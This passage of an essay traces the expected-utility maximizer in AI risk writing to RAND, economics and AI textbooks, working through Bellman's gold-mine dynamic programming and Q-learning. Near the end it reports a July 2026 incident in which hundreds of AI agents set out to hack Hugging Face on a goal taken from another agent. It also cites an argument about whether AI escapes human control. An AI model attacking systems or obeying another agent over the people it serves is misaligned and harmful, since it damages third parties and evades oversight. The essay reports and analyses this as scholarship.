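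The case for RAND as a direct source is the weakest of the three. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom cited a RAND publication in the works compared above. The expected utility theorem is also older than RAND, since von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book in 1944 and Project RAND began in December 1945. The closest thing to deterrence theory in these works is Omohundro's agent that shows rivals a taste for revenge, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman. Hutter cited Bellman, who worked at RAND, and Omohundro cited Hutter in his 2012 chapter, but by then Omohundro had been arguing from von Neumann's work for five years. All three writers are too young to have worked at RAND in the 1950s, and Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, had no professors to pass on its ideas.

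The textbook explains why readers accepted the maximizer better than it explains where risk writers got it. Yudkowsky's "supergoals" and "desirability" are not Russell and Norvig's terms. He and Bostrom cited the book only on other points, and Omohundro cited it to show that AI had adopted a theory he had already taken from economics. But students at hundreds of universities had learned from the book to think of AI as rational agents, so risk writers could present a maximizer to them with little introduction. Maximization is now a routine assumption. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adopts expected utility maximization as its account of instrumental rationality and calls this the standard assumption in the relevant work on machine learning and AI safety.

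Omohundro named his sources, which show that he took his maximizer almost entirely from economics and Bayesian statistics. Yudkowsky fits the Bayesian part of this account. He cited Jaynes and later used Allais's puzzle, but he seems to have worked out his 2001 scheme from Bayes' rule himself. I. J. Good, another Bayesian statistician, wrote one of the founding texts on AI risk in 1965 and later defined type II rationality. He predicted that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) starts its history of the idea with Good. His argument requires a machine that is good at designing machines, but it doesn't require a utility function.

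Bostrom's work doesn't fit well with RAND, economics or the textbook as a source, because most of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) applies to any competent planner, not only to utility maximizers. Burden and colleagues write that he examined superintelligences as rational utility maximizers, which is true of his paperclip factory story but less true of the 2012 paper.

The citations don't establish where AI risk writing got its maximizer, partly because the possible sources overlap. Russell and Norvig took utility theory from economics, so anyone who learned it from them learned some economics too. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, treats expected utility as the common foundation of economics and AI, and quotes David Parkes and Michael Wellman as saying that AI researchers aim to construct "a synthetic homo economicus".

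A missing citation is also weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of writers who learned the idea from RAND would cite a RAND publication, and 2% of other writers would. A bibliography without one then multiplies the odds of a RAND source by 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's bibliographies both lack one, and together they would multiply the odds by about 0.51 if they were independent. But Bostrom co-edited the book in which Yudkowsky's chapter appeared, so they probably shared some of their reading, and treating their bibliographies as separate evidence repeats MYCIN's mistake with the headache and the stiff neck. Letters, notes and early mailing lists would be better evidence of what each had read.

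### Bellman's gold mines

RAND contributed to both sides of the older dispute between satisficing and maximizing. Newell and Shaw worked there when they wrote the Logic Theorist and GPS with Simon, and the Logic Theorist ran on RAND's computer. In 1953 RAND circulated Simon's first draft on satisficing and published Bellman's *An Introduction to the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, which is about finding the best decisions in processes with many stages.

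Richard Bellman, a Stanford mathematician, consulted for RAND in the summers. In 1949 he asked a RAND colleague, Ed Paxson, what the organization was interested in, and Paxson suggested multistage decisions. Bellman tells the story in his autobiography, excerpted in Dreyfus (2002), *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. He later gave up his tenured post to work at RAND. He says he chose the name "dynamic programming" to hide mathematical research from a Secretary of Defense named Wilson, who hated the word "research". This can't be quite right, because Charles Wilson took office in January 1953 and Bellman had already used the name in a 1952 paper.

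Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) contains dynamic programming's best-known early example, in which one delicate machine can dig in either of two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. A dig in Anaconda succeeds with probability p and brings up a fraction r of the gold there. Otherwise it brings up nothing and the machine breaks for good. Bonanza has its own probability q and fraction s. Bellman wrote that the example's equation "arose in multi-strike analysis", so the machine presumably began as a bomber that might not return.

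Let f(x, y) be the most gold the owner can expect when Anaconda holds x and Bonanza holds y. Then

f(x, y) = max { p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)], q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)] }

Each expression inside the braces covers one choice for the next dig. It adds the gold from that dig to the most the owner can expect afterwards, then multiplies the sum by the chance that the machine survives. Bellman called the underlying idea the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision, the later ones must be the best for the state it leads to.

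Suppose that each mine holds 100. In Anaconda the machine survives 60% of digs and takes half of the gold, and in Bonanza it survives 90% and takes a fifth. If there is time for only one dig, Anaconda is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 and Bonanza 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the owner should choose Anaconda. With time for two digs, the calculation uses the best value of the last dig:

Anaconda first: 0.6 × (50 + 18) = 40.8

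Bonanza first: 0.9 × (20 + 30) = 45

The 18 is the value of a last dig in Bonanza, the better choice once Anaconda has only 50 left. The 30 is the value of a last dig in Anaconda. The owner should dig in Bonanza first and then risk the machine in Anaconda.

With twenty digs there are more than a million possible orders, but the owner has only 210 different choices to consider, because only the number of earlier digs in each mine matters. She can solve them one at a time, working backwards from the last dig. With no limit on digs, she should divide the expected gain from the next dig in each mine by the chance that it breaks the machine, and choose the mine with the higher ratio. The ratio starts at 30/0.4 = 75 for Anaconda and 18/0.1 = 180 for Bonanza. Bonanza's stays higher for four digs, until the mine holds about 41.

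According to Bellman, the older method of comparing every complete sequence of decisions involves so many dimensions that it sometimes makes even a modern computer "cringe". He blamed this on "a demand for too much information", and Simon had the same complaint about economic theory. Simon concluded that people look for something good enough, while Bellman still wanted the best answer and looked for a way to find it with less calculation.

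### From the equation to reinforcement learning

The gold mine is an example of a Markov decision process. Such a process has a set of states, the acts available in each, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the present state and act. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no further difference. The value V of a state s satisfies the general form of Bellman's equation:

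V(s) = max over acts a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, R is the reward, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the gold mine, γ is 1. The equation applies the expected utility formula one step at a time, with the total discounted reward as the utility.

*A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, from a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, credits Bellman with Markov decision processes and dynamic programming, and says that researchers extended them into decision-theoretic planning in the 1990s. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, drew on Bellman's work more directly. In *Turing Award 2025*, a note congratulating Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on the prize, Chris Watkins recalls reading a paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson on a flight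 home from a conference in 1987. The paper described a program that learned to balance a pole. Watkins was fascinated but could find no theory that explained why it worked. He found one in his company's library, in Bellman and Dreyfus's *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962). RAND held the copyright on the book, which Bellman and Dreyfus had dedicated to von Neumann.

Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that the decision maker knew all the probabilities. Watkins asked how an animal or a program inside such a process could learn good choices without knowing the probabilities. His answer was Q-learning, published in his 1989 thesis. The program keeps an estimate of the value of each act in each state. After each act, it moves the estimate for that act part of the way towards the reward it received plus its highest estimate for the next state.

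Suppose a learner has two digs left and estimates that digging in Bonanza is worth 40. It digs, gets 20 and reaches a state that it correctly values at 30, for a total of 50. Moving its estimate a tenth of the way from 40 to 50 gives 41. If the machine had broken, the estimate would have moved a tenth of the way to 0, giving 36. Because nine digs in ten succeed, repeated attempts bring the estimate close to 0.9 × 50 = 45, the figure from Bellman's equation, without the learner needing to know the 0.9. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof that, under suitable conditions, such estimates converge to the right values.

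Reinforcement learning didn't come from RAND alone. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to Turing in 1948 and to a neural network that Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated on a computer in 1954. According to *The communities of sequential decision problems*, Hamilton and Jacobi introduced the equation's recursion in the 1800s. RAND developed it into a general method for decisions under uncertainty when computers were starting to make the calculations possible.

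Bellman's work therefore reached AI mainly through engineering. Hutter built AIXI on it, and designers still train programs to maximize expected reward. A risk writer who describes such a program uses mathematics from RAND, even if she doesn't know where it came from.

### What the historians claim

Several historians give RAND a larger role than the bibliographies do. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson, Lorraine Daston and four other historians describe a "Cold War rationality", which their publisher sums up as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical", and they count Simon among its makers. GPS was formal, algorithmic and mechanical, but it didn't optimize. Foka-Kavalieraki (2025), in *A Tale of Two Rationalities*, explains that the book includes critics like Simon because they worked within the same framework of rules. By this definition, the movement includes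 both satisficing and maximizing, so it cannot explain why AI shifted from one to the other.

A working group at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dated Cold War rationality from August 1945 to the early 1980s, and thought it had begun to lose its appeal in the 1970s. Yudkowsky published his first long work on AI safety in 2001, about two decades after that period ended. For RAND's ideas to reach him, someone had to teach them or write them down in the meantime, and economics courses and AI textbooks are the obvious candidates. The ideas may therefore have come from RAND, but only by way of economics or the textbooks.

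Amadae's *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018) centres on game theory and nuclear strategy. She argues that the military's need for command and control encouraged a theory of agency that "in principle leaves no distinction between human beings and artificial intelligences". This could help explain why people found it natural to ask what a machine would choose. But Newell and Simon also classed both people and computers as symbol systems, without giving them utilities. And risk writers borrowed mainly from the part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book about a single chooser. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, faces an owner it can outwit, so it doesn't have to work out an equal's best reply. Amadae herself notes that RAND's staff had lost faith in game theory as a science of war by the 1960s.

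Foka-Kavalieraki distinguishes two traditions within economics. One developed at Princeton, RAND and similar institutions, started from axioms, and treated decisions as a problem of control. The other developed in Chicago's economics department and studied the choices people make in markets. RAND's treatment of the Chicago economist Ronald Coase illustrates the distance between them. His 1963 report for RAND, which proposed auctioning radio frequencies, stayed unpublished for about three decades. By this division, Omohundro took his agent from the axiomatic side, while Friedman and Stigler, with whom Simon argued, belonged to Chicago. Savage is hard to place because he wrote one of the founding texts of the axiomatic theory but taught at Chicago and published with Friedman on choice under risk in 1948.

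Weintraub (2017), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, a review of two of these histories, questions economists' "linear narratives" of their discipline as developing autonomously and progressively. A history that ran straight from RAND to AI risk writing would also leave out accidents such as Watkins's find in a company library. Bellman was embarrassed that he had taken years to see that dynamic programming applied to control theory, and he similarly warned that hindsight makes such developments look more logical than they were.

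Recent papers on AI safety give different origins for their ideas, depending on what they are explaining. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom it calls philosophers, then discusses the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their concerns into a technical research programme. *Math for AI safety* (2026) attributes the view of an agent as a utility maximizer to economics and game theory, and also presents a view of the agent as an active predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes its definition of a rational agent from decision theory, citing Ramsey, Savage, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, but adds that agency involves more than maximizing expected utility. These attributions support the account that the formula came from economics, but they are poor evidence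 of what Yudkowsky had read by 2001.

Some AI safety research has little to do with a maximizer. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) treats research on utility-maximizing agents as one strand among several, and compares work on robustness and reliability with older safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power. The origins of AI safety as a whole may therefore differ from those of its maximizer.

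### Origin and truth

Even if Amadae is right that nuclear strategy shaped the theory of rational choice, the theory could still be true and could still forecast well what advanced AI will do. The gold-mining rule may have begun with bombers, but it correctly solves the gold-mining problem. Samuel Karlin and Hal Shapiro found a counterexample to it among more complicated problems, and that counterexample would hold no matter who had paid for the research.

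An idea's origin matters more to someone who accepts it only on authority. If she believes that machines will maximize utility because economists assume that people do, she has little reason left to believe it once she learns that Friedman defended such assumptions only for their predictions. Omohundro, however, offered an argument, so a critic has to find the fault in it, as Bales tried to do with the coherence argument.

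Knowing where the maximizer came from can help a critic decide where to look for the fault. Bellman wrote that the mathematics of control assumed a decision maker who understands cause and effect, knows the objective and how long the process will last, and can measure the present state exactly. He thought these assumptions often failed in practice. In problems of society, he wrote, "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise". RAND's clients usually supplied an objective, so researchers there had little need for a theory of where objectives come from. Russell's case against the standard model begins with the lack of such a theory.

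Amadae uses history in a similar way when she calls game theory a model of action "best suited to antagonistic encounters". Her suspicion is reasonable, and we can check it. It applies to a theory about rivals, but not to the walker with the umbrella, who can maximize expected utility without an opponent. Whether it applies to an AI system depends on whether the system faces opponents, and we can't learn that from the history of the 1950s.

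Naudé starts from the same economic theory as Omohundro and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Savage thought that expected utility applied to "small worlds", where the chooser can list the possibilities. Naudé argues that AI systems built on the theory are confined to such worlds and are therefore unlikely to escape human control. But people may still use a machine in settings where the theory behind it isn't justified. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and according to *Math for AI safety* they got this goal from another agent, not from a human. The incident is evidence against the idea that such systems stay in small worlds, but it doesn't show that the agents were maximizing anything.
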